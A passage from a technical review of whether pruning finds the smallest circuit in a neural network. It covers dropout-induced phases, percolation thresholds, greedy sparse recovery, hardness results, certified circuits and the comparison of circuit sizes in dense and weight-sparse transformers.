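In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) used dropout to remove units at random. Dropout sets the outputs of the chosen units to zero, with a new choice every time the network runs, and scales up the others to compensate. Engineers usually use it only during training, but Pan and colleagues also used it during testing, and they varied the training and testing rates separately on dense networks trained on MNIST. These two rates are the axes of their map.

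What separates the phases is how the test loss L changes with the number of training images N, according to the fit L ∝ N^α:

- In "eumentia", α is negative, so more training data lowers the loss.
- In "dementia", α is positive. The network has learned the task, but removing so many units during testing makes the loss rise with more training data.
- In "amentia", α is close to zero, because too much dropout during training has prevented the network from learning.

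The loss is about the same for every N on the boundary between eumentia and dementia. To locate the boundary, Pan and colleagues plotted the loss against (q − q_c)·(log N)^(1/σ), where q is the dropout rate in testing. They chose the critical rate q_c and the exponent σ that brought the curves for different N closest together.

| Dropout in training | Critical dropout in testing | Exponent σ |
|---|---|---|
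| 10% | 60% | 0.8 ± 0.1 |
| 20% | 73% | 1.1 ± 0.4 |
| 30% | 77% | 0.9 ± 0.3 |
| 40% | 81% | 1.0 ± 0.3 |
| 50% | 83% | 0.8 ± 0.1 |

The critical point moved a long way even though the architecture, task and removal rule stayed the same. Networks trained more with missing units tolerated the loss of more units later. The exponent showed no clear trend. The boundaries between the three phases also moved with the network's width and depth, but all three phases remained.

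The critical points are more reliable than the exponents. A good fit would have a reduced chi-squared (a measure of the remaining error relative to the noise) of about 1, but the best fit had 27 and the others had more than 100. An ordinary power law fitted almost equally well and gave nearly the same critical points, so we can't tell from these data which kind of transition it is.

These boundaries also don't limit the size of the smallest circuit. Each loss is an average over 100 random sets of removed units per trained network, so it describes a typical mask, not the best one. The boundary marks where extra data stops helping, which isn't quite a collapse point, and accuracy falls too gradually near it to have a clear critical point of its own.

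### Critical points and critical exponents

An earlier paper, *Universality of Winning Tickets* (2021), compared exponents between image classifiers. It fitted the error after iterative magnitude pruning with a curve that has separate parameters for where the error starts to rise and how steeply it rises. The steepness, γ, acts as a critical exponent. Two networks could have the same γ and start to fail at very different sparsities, so a shared exponent wouldn't imply a shared collapse point.

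Percolation has the same distinction between critical points and exponents. In a random graph where each pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, the critical point for random node removal is one divided by the average number of links per node. With an average of 5 links, the giant cluster disappears when 20% of the nodes remain, and with 10 links, when 10% remain, but the exponents are the same. Square and triangular lattices also share exponents but have different critical points.

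The order of removal also moves the critical point in the same graph. Almeira, Billoni and Perotti (2019), in *Scaling of percolation transitions on Erdös-Rényi networks under centrality-based attacks*, studied random graphs with an average of 5 links per node. They first removed either the nodes with the most links or those with the highest betweenness, meaning the nodes that lie on the most shortest paths between other nodes. They ranked the nodes either once at the start or again after every removal, much like the choice between one-shot and iterative pruning. The exponent ν in the table describes how quickly the transition sharpens as the graph grows. The figures for random removal come from theory.

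| Order of removal | Nodes removed at the critical point | ν |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 3 |
| Betweenness, ranked once | 56% | 2.8 |
| Number of links, ranked once | 47% | 2.7 |
| Number of links, ranked again each time | 34% | 2.6 |
| Betweenness, ranked again each time | 30% | 1.5 |

Almeira and colleagues conclude that both methods that rank only once have exponents consistent with random removal, but the critical points of these methods are far below 80%. Ranking by betweenness after every removal also changes the exponents, and the graph then seems intact until just before it breaks apart. The evidence on the exponents is unclear for ranking by links after every removal.

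These attacks are designed to break the graph early, whereas pruning is meant to preserve a network for as long as possible. We can avoid the threshold altogether by removing nodes in an order that keeps the graph connected. We first remove any nodes outside the giant cluster. After that, we can always remove some node without splitting the rest, such as the end of a branch in a tree that links all the remaining nodes, until only one is left. The same graph can therefore break apart after we remove 30% of its nodes, after 80%, or never, depending on the order. A neural network does have a minimum size, because it has to compute something as well as stay connected. But a sharp transition under one order of removal doesn't show that we have reached that minimum.

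### An experiment that would separate the readings

None of these studies compares critical points and exponents for several pruning criteria on the same trained network. Doing so would test the two readings directly. One could prune copies of one trained network at random, by magnitude, by the path score, with a second-order method, and with a method that can restore weights. After pruning, every copy would need the same amount of further training, or none. Repeating this at several widths would show whether the collapse sharpens as the network grows, as it should in a real phase transition. Repeating it with several training runs would show how much of the variation comes from the weights.

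If the collapse point is a property of the network, every sensible criterion for choosing weights should give nearly the same collapse point. Randomly rescaling the units before pruning shouldn't move it. The statistical-dimension formula should also predict it without an L1 penalty, although the removed weights may then be too large for the formula's two bounds to meet.

If the critical points differ while the exponents agree, the networks fail in the same way, but the algorithm determines the sparsity at which they fail. This result seems more likely given that language models collapse at higher sparsities under newer methods, but nobody has measured their exponents. If the critical points agree, researchers would still need to check for smaller masks, since the criteria might all miss the same ones. The Cubist Spiral network would be a good place to start, because Zhang and Papyan's search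 has already found smaller masks there than pruning did.

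## When can the smallest circuit be guaranteed?

To be sure that no smaller circuit exists, we need to prove either that an algorithm always finds the smallest solution or that nothing smaller works. Such proofs exist for some linear problems and for very small trained networks.

### When greedy selection is provably right

Suppose that we want to write a target y as a weighted sum of as few columns as possible from a fixed list. Each column might hold one hidden unit's outputs on all the training examples, scaled to length 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the sum greedily:

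1. Start with no columns, so that the residual (the part of y that remains unexplained) is y itself.
2. Add the column that correlates most strongly with the residual, positively or negatively.
3. Refit the weights of all the chosen columns by least squares and recompute the residual.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the residual is zero.

Pruning removes parts and this method adds them, but neither revisits a choice.

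Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proved a condition under which the method finds the smallest solution. It depends on the coherence μ, the largest absolute correlation between two different columns. If y is exactly a weighted sum of m columns and

m < ½(1 + 1/μ),

then no other solution is as small, and orthogonal matching pursuit finds it. With μ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.5, so the guarantee covers solutions of up to five columns, however long the list is. With μ = 1, two columns are identical, like h₁ and h₂ in the cancelling pair, and the right-hand side is 1. Every solution has at least one column, so the guarantee is empty.

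The method may still succeed, because this bound has to cover every target that the columns could form. Tropp gives a more precise condition for a particular target, based on regressing each unused column on the columns in the smallest solution. If the absolute values of the coefficients sum to less than 1 for every unused column, the method finds the solution. The cancelling pair meets this condition, since h₃ is the solution and the sum is 0 for both unused columns.

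It fails in the other earlier example, where y = a + b and c is a + b plus a little noise. Regressing c, scaled to length 1, on a and b gives two coefficients of about 0.705, for a total of 1.41. The method picks c first because c correlates most strongly with y. After two steps it has selected c and either a or b, which can't reproduce y exactly, although a and b together can.

Coherence also reflects only the most similar pair of columns. A sharper version of the bound adds up each column's correlations with several others. In one of Tropp's examples, the correlation between two columns shrinks by a constant factor with each step between them in the list. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.2 and each step shrinks it fivefold, the simple bound covers only two columns, while the sharper one covers any number.

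Real outputs are rarely an exact sum of a few columns, and the guarantee for approximate solutions is weaker. With μ = 0.1 and three columns, the error is at most about 4.4 times the error of the best three columns.

### Would the guarantee carry over to a deep network?

The theorem applies directly to a network's last layer if the hidden units stay fixed and the output is a weighted sum of them. It would apply to the whole network only if each weight contributed a fixed column that adds to the others. But removing a weight in an early layer changes what later units compute, so the columns change during pruning. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci avoided this problem for networks with one hidden layer by giving each on-off pattern its own block of columns.

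The columns would also need to be nearly uncorrelated. A single pair with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the simple bound to one column, and trained networks can contain near-duplicate units. Even if both conditions held, the result would apply to k_retrained rather than k_fixed, because least squares gives the chosen columns new weights.

### Why no fast method always works

Without such conditions, we could try every mask. A network with 34 removable neurons has about 17 billion masks, and one with 72 removable filters has about 5 × 10²¹. A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A computer can sort 34 names instantly, even though they have far more possible orderings than either network has masks. But nobody has found a similar shortcut for finding sparse solutions.

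Probably no fast algorithm can always find the sparsest solution, because the problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) would also give fast solutions to many other problems for which researchers have found none in decades of trying. Tropp notes that even approximating the best sparse solution is NP-hard if there are no restrictions on the matrix's columns.

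Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved similar results for circuits in fully connected networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Their basic version of the problem keeps the trained weights and sets every neuron outside the circuit to zero, so the minimum is k_fixed, counted in neurons. Deciding whether any circuit of at most a given size works for one input is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed circuit is easy to check. If the circuit must work for every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit is hard, and the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

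Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit is small. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much either. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within whatever percentage of it we choose. This doesn't settle whether a looser guarantee, such as ten times the minimum, is possible. So no fast pruning algorithm can have a collapse point equal to the minimum circuit on every network.

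A fast algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a working circuit with at least one neuron whose removal would break it. The algorithm puts the neurons in any order and removes the first half. If the rest still works, it removes more, and if not, it restores some, halving the range each time. The search ends when removing the first j neurons works but removing the next one as well fails. This takes only about 20 tests for a million neurons. That next neuron is necessary, but all the others in the circuit may be useless. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a well-known circuit-discovery algorithm, which removes one component at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would help explain why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts. Whether a fast algorithm can always find a subset-minimal circuit, with no limit on its size, is still an open problem.

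Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they silence neurons in an animal to see which ones a behaviour needs. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, studied a simple model in which each neuron is on or off and the behaviour occurs if an output neuron ever switches on. They proved that finding a minimal or minimum working set is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably much harder.

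The difficulty comes from loops. A circuit of 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ possible states, and it may pass through a huge number of them before the output neuron switches on. Sharma and Srivastava show that predicting whether that neuron will ever switch on is already PSPACE-hard, even if each neuron has at most six connections. This result doesn't carry over to an image classifier without loops, because a single pass through the layers is enough to compute its output.

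### What a hardness result says about one network

These results concern the hardest cases in an infinite family of problems. We can't infer from them how long a search would take for one particular network, or whether pruning has missed the minimum. Zhang and Papyan, for example, could train all 25,992 masks on their list for the narrowest spiral network.

Some methods can also solve certain hard problems without trying every candidate. Jokar and Pfetsch (2007), in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, computed the sparsest solutions to small systems of equations with branch-and-cut, which discards groups of candidates once it can prove that none of them beats the best solution so far. They used these exact solutions to judge faster methods. For circuits that have to work on only one input, Adolfi and colleagues point out that we could translate the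 search into a logic problem and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice.

The smallest circuit might also be easier to find in trained networks than in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or not minimal. That evidence is ambiguous, since a poor method can fail even on an easy problem.

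### Checking a circuit on every input in a region

Hadad and colleagues require a circuit to match the full network throughout a region of inputs, and they check this with software that proves properties of neural networks. Researchers usually test a circuit only on a sample of inputs, so it may differ from the network on slightly altered ones. For digits, the region contains every image that differs from one of three sample images by at most 0.01 in each pixel. The circuit's score for the correct digit must stay within 2 of the full network's score.

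To check this, they join the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input. A verifier, α,β-CROWN, then computes how far apart the two scores could be. It passes ranges of possible values through the layers, and if the final range is too wide to decide, it splits the problem into smaller cases. Apart from this check, the search for a circuit is ordinary greedy removal. It works backwards from the later layers, sets each part to zero in turn and leaves it out if the circuit still passes.

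The table compares this with the same greedy removal checked only on the three sample images. Sizes and times are averages over at least 100 circuits per task.

| Task | Parts in network | Kept, sampled | Kept, certified | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
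| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

(The paper also gives the digit network as 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

The certified circuits are between 2% and 26% larger, and all of them hold over the region. They take thousands of times longer to find, but far less time than trying every mask would. The digit network averages about 18 seconds per neuron tested, and at that rate checking all 17 billion masks would take nearly 10,000 years.

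The size of the certified circuit depends on how strict the test is. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel in the digit images to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average circuit grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8. Each circuit is certified only for three images of one class and slightly changed versions of them, not for the whole task.

In one pair of traffic-sign circuits, greedy removal stopped above the minimum. The sampled circuit had 35 filters, while the certified circuit for the same images had 26. The certified region includes the sample images, so the 26-filter circuit also passes the sampled test. The minimum for that test is therefore at most 26 filters, even with every remaining weight kept at its trained value. Hadad and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, and a gap this large may be unusual, since the two methods' averages are close.

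### When greedy removal can't get stuck

The certificates in the table prove that the circuits are faithful but not that they are small. Greedy removal is more reliable if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that any circuit that passes will still pass after we add other parts of the network. The test isn't monotonic if we set the missing parts to zero, because adding one half of a cancelling pair can break a working circuit.

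If the test is monotonic, a single pass of greedy removal always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose it ended in a circuit C that contained a smaller working circuit. Then C would have some part p that the smaller circuit doesn't use. When the algorithm tried removing p, the remaining parts included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they would have passed the test. The algorithm would then have removed p, so p couldn't be in C.

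To make the test monotonic, Hadad and colleagues let the parts outside the circuit take the values they have on other images from a region at least as large as the first. The circuit must stay faithful whichever image supplies these values. Adding a part to the circuit then fixes that part at its value for the actual image, and the smaller circuit already had to stay faithful when the part took that value.

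This argument also requires that, if some parts take their values from one image and the rest from another, a single image in the region can produce the same combination. Real networks may not meet this condition, and Hadad and colleagues don't report checking whether theirs do. The cancelling pair violates it because h₁ and h₂ are always equal. We could instead test every combination of values, but then h₃ alone would fail, because h₁ and h₂ would no longer cancel. This test would be monotonic, but the minimum circuit would have three units instead of one.

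### Proving that nothing smaller works

To find the minimum circuit, rather than just a subset-minimal one, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose removal breaks the full network. If the test is monotonic, every working circuit contains at least one part from every blocking set. If a working circuit contained none, removing the blocking set would leave that circuit intact, so the remaining network would still work, contradicting the definition of a blocking set.

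Conversely, any set of parts that includes a member of every blocking set must work. If it didn't, all the parts outside it would form a blocking set, and the set would include none of them. The minimum circuit is therefore the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set, known as a minimum hitting set.

For example, suppose that a signal has to pass through part a, and then either through b or through c and d in turn. A circuit works if it contains a complete route. If greedy removal tries b first, it succeeds, and it then can't remove anything else. It stops at a, c and d, which is subset-minimal but not the smallest circuit. The hitting-set method tries removing single parts and then pairs, skipping any pair that contains a blocking set it has already found:

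| Removals tried | Blocking sets found so far | Smallest hitting set | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parts | {a} | {a} | No |
| Pairs | {a}, {b, c}, {b, d} | {a, b} | Yes |

The second row proves that every working circuit has at least two parts. Since a and b work, the minimum is two.

Even if the method stops early, it gives a lower bound on the size of the minimum circuit, because the smallest hitting set for the blocking sets found so far is never larger than that circuit. A pruned circuit whose size equals this bound must therefore be a minimum circuit.

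Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, but existing solvers often do it quickly. Finding the blocking sets can take much longer. The digit network has 6,579 sets of up to three neurons, and sets of four would add 46,376 more. Hadad and colleagues stopped at sets of three and, for each of 50 images, looked for a circuit that had to hold only around that image. With 14 checks running in parallel and a limit of 30 seconds each, one image could take up to about four hours.

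No greedy circuit was smaller than its lower bound, as the theory requires. In some runs the greedy circuit was the same size as the bound, and in some the hitting set passed the test, but Hadad and colleagues don't report how many runs had either result. If the test was monotonic in the runs where the greedy circuit matched the bound, greedy removal reached the true minimum in those runs. This is the best evidence so far that greedy removal can stop at a limit set by the network.

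But the proof fails without monotonicity. In the network with the cancelling pair, removing any single unit breaks the output, so the method would give a lower bound of three even though h₃ alone is enough. The results also come from a network with only 10,479 trainable parameters. Verifiers can handle some networks with millions, but transformers remain a major challenge, so the method can't yet provide a lower bound for a model such as LLaMA-2-7B.

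## Can pruned circuit sizes be compared between models?

The circuit sizes of two models are hard to compare without lower bounds for transformers. If a search finds a 100-edge circuit in one model and a 1,000-edge circuit in another, the second might still contain a 50-edge circuit. To prove that the first model has the smaller minimum circuit, we would have to show that no circuit of 100 edges or fewer works in the second.

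In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI compared circuit sizes between ordinary, dense language models and models they trained to have mostly zero weights. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller.

### Sparse training and learned masks

The models learn to predict Python code. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The fraction of weights set to zero rises gradually over the first half of training and reaches about 99.9% in the sparsest models. Training still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so one can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. Each neuron ends up with only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

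Each of the 20 tasks used to measure circuits is a simple choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should come next.

For each task, they look for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the task loss at or below 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a channel through which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream (the list of numbers that each layer adds to and passes on). They mean-ablate every node outside the set, freezing it at its average value over the pretraining data. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. Their main measure of interpretability is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of edges in the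 circuit.

The search gives each node i a number τ_i between −1 and 1, and keeps the node if τ_i is positive. It trains these numbers to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets the price of a node. The on-off decision is a step function, which is flat everywhere except at zero, so its true gradient gives training nothing to follow. Gao and colleagues therefore use a surrogate gradient. They keep the step when they run the model, but compute gradients as if it were a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid s = 1/(1 + e^(−τ/T)), whose slope is s(1 − s)/T. With T = 1, the slope is 0.25 at τ = 0 and still about 0.20 at τ = −1. A removed node therefore keeps receiving updates and can come back, so the search isn't greedy.

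After the masks are trained, a binary search adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just meets the target. This resembles the binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit, which guarantees only that at least one node is necessary. The method also fits a scale and a shift to the circuit's final outputs, so the sizes bound something slightly looser than k_fixed.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the settings for this search are hard to choose, so they tuned them separately for every model and task, with 256 pruning runs each. They report that early results are generally poor and improve dramatically by the end. Learned masks gave much smaller circuits at every target loss than attribution, which ranks nodes by a gradient-based score, so the sizes from attribution were far above the minimum. The sizes from learned masks may be too, since the algorithm often leaves nodes that have almost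 no effect.

### The circuit that closes a string

The simplest circuit in the paper selects either a single or a double quotation mark. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the mark that opened the string. One is positive for both marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

A later attention head uses both signals. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies information, called the value, mostly from the positions where the two match best. In this head, the query is nearly constant, the first neuron supplies the key, and the second supplies the value. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies a positive number for a double mark or a negative one for a single mark. That number raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

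The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components (the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel) have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including those 9, so a reader could trace all of them.

However, the algorithm didn't produce the counts of 12 and 9 by itself. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each, including time removing unnecessary nodes by hand. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, they also removed some redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate, which is closer to refitting than to pure pruning.

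### The ratio of two overshoots

Call the found size divided by the true minimum the overshoot. If M_D and M_S are the minimum sizes in the dense and the sparse model, and a_D and a_S are the overshoots, then

measured ratio = (a_D·M_D) / (a_S·M_S) = true ratio × (a_D / a_S).

The measured ratio is right if the two overshoots are equal, however large they are. If they differ, it can be wrong by any amount. With a measured ratio of 16 and some invented overshoots, the true ratio would be:

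| Overshoot, dense | Overshoot, sparse | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 53 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

In the third row, sparse training still helps, but much less than it appears to. The advantage would disappear only if the dense model's overshoot were nearly 20. Fischer and Burkholz's pruning methods missed a known solution by a factor of at least 60, so overshoots of that size do occur. But those methods were greedy and searched random networks. Learning masks on a trained network is a stronger search, so an overshoot of 20 would be surprising here, although nobody seems to have measured it.

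### Which way is the bias likely to run?

One reason to expect a larger overshoot in the dense model is that the search removes nodes rather than individual edges, so it counts every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes, whether or not the task needs it. If one layer of a dense model needs 10 inputs and 10 neurons but the search keeps 20 of each, the number of edges rises from 100 to 400, because every input connects to every neuron. In a sparse model where each neuron connects to only two of the inputs, the same mistake raises the number from 20 to 40. The ratio of dense to sparse edges therefore rises from 5 to 10.

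Interactions between nodes probably skew the comparison in the same direction. A neuron in a dense model receives signals from every node in the layer before it, so there are more groups of nodes whose effects partly cancel, and these are hard to remove one at a time. A researcher can also find the unneeded parts of a 12-node circuit by hand, but not those of a circuit with thousands of nodes.

Pruning may also understate the ratio between two models' circuit sizes. If the search leaves about the same number of spare parts in every circuit, it inflates small circuits by a larger percentage. For example, found sizes of 160 and 10 have a ratio of 16, but if each includes five spare parts, the true ratio is 155/5 = 31. Sparse models also tend to be wider than dense ones of similar ability, and extra width made pruning overshoot the minimal size by more on Zhang and Papyan's spiral.

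The edge count seems to be the strongest of these effects, so 16 is more likely to be too high than too low. But this is a guess about the direction of the bias, and we can't estimate its size from these arguments.

### Would a stable ratio settle it?

Gao and colleagues found a size ratio of about 16 across a range of target losses, so the result is unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of 0.15. But errors in the exact sizes could still bias the ratio by a constant factor, since overshoots of 4 and 1.2 at every target loss would also give a constant 16.

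A ratio that stayed the same across search methods would be better evidence. If learned masks shrank both circuits to a fifth of the size that attribution found, and the ratio stayed at 16, both overshoots must have fallen by the same factor. The ratio could still be biased, either by coincidence or because both methods miss the same circuits, but each further method that gave the same ratio would make a large bias less likely.

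A different comparison shows how much the method can matter. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained existing language models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. Each round removes the lowest-scoring edges, then trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, to restore the original model's outputs. The method keeps a cut only if accuracy and general language ability stay within 5% limits. The study covers four behaviours in eight models and compares the resulting circuits with those found in the original models by several methods, including EAP, EAP-GP and EAP-IG, which use gradients to score edges.

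| Search on the original model | Average size relative to the condensed circuit |
|---|---|
| Random order | 103 |
| EAP | 18.4 |
| EAP-GP | 10.6 |
| EAP-IG | 8.1 |
| Same search as for the condensed model, without training | 7.4 |

The condensed circuits are the same in every row, so only the search on the original model changes the ratio. Someone who used EAP could have reported an 18-fold reduction, more than twice the reduction in the last row. A better search might lower the ratio further. The evidence that condensed circuits are smaller is stronger than the evidence for how much smaller they are, because the condensed circuit was smaller in 29 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model even when the same search was used on both models.

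Senthil Kumar also checked some of the small condensed circuits for removable edges by testing every subset of their edges. This is feasible because a circuit of 13 edges has only 8,192 subsets. Of the 19 circuits tested, 11 contained no smaller working circuit, and the other eight had removable edges. The paper calls the 11 "exactly minimal", but they are only subset-minimal, since a smaller circuit could use edges outside the ones tested. The corresponding circuits in the original models were all too large to test this way, so we know almost nothing about the overshoot on that side of the ratio.

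Even the ranking of two models by circuit size can depend on the target loss. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from transformers that predict steps in formal proofs. They compared models that had started reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from different checkpoints. The ranking changed when they raised the target loss from 0.04 to 0.08, but it did not depend on whether they counted the query and key sides of attention as separate nodes. They didn't compare dense models with sparse ones, so this isn't direct evidence against the 16-fold result, but it shows why one target loss isn't enough.

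### A replication with smaller models

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the OpenAI comparison with two-layer models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. It compared a dense model 128 channels wide with three sparse models that were 1,024 to 4,096 channels wide and 98.4% to 99.8% sparse.

The main result mostly held up. On two tasks that involve choosing the right pronoun, every sparse model had smaller circuits than the dense one at a given loss. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The models have between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights, so the comparison doesn't give a precise estimate of the advantage. But it suggests that sparse models have smaller circuits when measured in nodes as well as edges, at least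 on some tasks.

Drori was more worried about what the small circuits mean. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which a sentence about a man should continue with "is" and one about a woman with "when", compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary pronoun task. Evidently, a search that optimises only for task loss can find small circuits for tasks the model doesn't do. If we want the smallest faithful circuit instead, the circuit that pruning finds can be too small as well as too large, so the overshoot can be below 1.

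In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) compared sparse and dense models without extracting circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. By their strictest measure, the rules worked for 15% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues. In Drori's models, they worked for 9.6% of the weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense model. This supports the claim that sparse training makes models easier to interpret, and the result can't be biased by a circuit search because the method doesn't use one. However, it doesn't show whether the circuits are 16 times smaller or five times smaller.

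### How ablation changes the size

Circuit size also depends on whether the pruning method replaces the removed nodes' activations with zeros, averages or values from another input (resampling). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model.

In Drori's experiments, zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. For the pronoun task, zero ablation needed about 10 nodes, while mean ablation would have needed about 100. This difference comes from the ablation alone and is nearly as large as the 16-fold difference between Gao and colleagues' models, though theirs is measured in edges rather than nodes. A commenter on Drori's post reports generally finding smaller circuits with mean ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also found zero ablation harsher. In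 its larger Pythia models, accuracy nearly vanished under zero ablation, while across all the models circuits kept 14–68% accuracy under mean ablation. The effect of the ablation therefore seems to vary from model to model. If it does, it won't cancel out of the ratio between two models' circuit sizes.

Replacing activations with values from a paired prompt can hide part of a circuit. In Gao and colleagues' task with sets and strings, the two prompts use the same variable name. The part of the circuit that copies the name has the same activations in both, so swapping them changes nothing, and the search can discard that part. Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores this way, but the circuits were less satisfying. When they instead drew replacement values from the whole pretraining distribution, the test was much harder to pass than with mean ablation.

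Normalisation, which divides a layer's activations by their overall scale, also causes differences. Suppose the scale is 10 in the full model and a node contributes 1 towards the right answer, which becomes 0.1 after normalisation. If pruning lowers the scale to 2, the same contribution becomes 0.5, so one node can have the effect of five such nodes in the full model. When Drori froze the scales at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger.

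Another reply to the post proposes a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate to make the loss as high as possible. The circuit passes only if the loss stays low. This prevents the search from choosing removals whose effects happen to cancel. With a perfect adversary, the test would also be monotonic, because adding a node to the circuit only reduces the adversary's options. Hadad and colleagues' guarantee for greedy removal would then apply. In practice, the adversary is also an approximate search, so it could miss the worst case.

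### What a sound comparison would publish

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Siyu Zhang, 2026) compares circuits for 100 image classes in a dense vision transformer and in versions pruned to 70% and 90% sparsity. The pruned models' circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's. But pruning had left only 30% and 10% of the weights, so removing weights without regard to the circuits would have shrunk them about 3.3 and 10 times. The pruned models' circuits were no smaller in nodes, averaging 15.6% to 15.9% of each model's nodes, compared with 15.0% in the dense model.

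This shows that the number of edges can fall substantially without any reduction in the number of nodes. It doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who trained their models to be sparse instead of pruning them afterwards.

Zhang also had to control for several ways the extraction could favour one model. Without a limit on how much normalisation could amplify the surviving activations, the pruned circuits looked smaller. The order of the training images also affected the comparison. On 20 classes, circuits in one 90%-sparse model were 1.5 percentage points larger than the dense model's when the images were in random order, but 6.1 points larger when all images of the target class came first.

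The circuits must also meet an equally demanding target. A fixed loss such as 0.15 may not be equally demanding, because two models with the same pretraining loss can differ on a particular task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead measures faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the performance of the circuit C, the full model M or the model with everything ablated, ∅. Suppose that full ablation gives a loss of 0.69, as guessing between two tokens would. If the dense model's own loss is 0.01 and the sparse model's is 0.14, a circuit with a loss of 0.15 recovers 79% of the dense model's performance but 98% of the sparse model's. The fixed target would then be harder on the sparse model. Zhang takes a stricter approach, measuring how well each circuit reproduces its own model's decisions, mistakes included, and trimming all the circuits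 for a class to the same level of agreement before counting nodes.

A sound comparison of dense and sparse models would therefore publish:

- circuit sizes in nodes and in edges, next to the model's total number of each;
- results for a range of targets, both as a fixed loss and relative to each model's own performance;
- the ratio under several search methods, with the same tuning effort and several random seeds for both models;
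- the ratio under more than one kind of ablation, with the normalisation scales both free and frozen;
- the number of nodes that a second pass can still remove from each circuit, singly and in pairs;
- the rules for choosing between parts with equal scores, which Sheng and Fu found could change how similar two circuits look.

None of these would reveal a much smaller circuit elsewhere in the dense model. To test for one, researchers could train dense and sparse models to contain a circuit of known size, as Fischer and Burkholz did with random networks, and measure how far pruning overshoots that size in each. If it overshot by a similar factor in both, we would have much better reason to trust the 16-fold difference. Gao and colleagues have released the weights and pruned circuits of their sparse models, so others can already test those circuits for unnecessary parts, but the larger uncertainty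 is in the dense models.

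## If the smallest circuit were found, would it be the network's mechanism?

If we could search every mask of a trained network, we would know the size of the smallest circuit that works, for which a collapse point gives only an upper bound. We might still not know how the network does the task, because it may do it in several ways at once.

### Two copies of the same input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a tiny network whose input, X, is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is A OR B, so it always equals X.

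To test a circuit, we set the nodes outside it to 0. {A} works, because A OR 0 is X. {B} works for the same reason, and {A, B} also works. Only the empty circuit fails, so {A} and {B} are both minimum circuits, and each leaves out half of the mechanism. Minimality gives us no reason to prefer one over the other. Nor does any other criterion that treats the nodes alike, since swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

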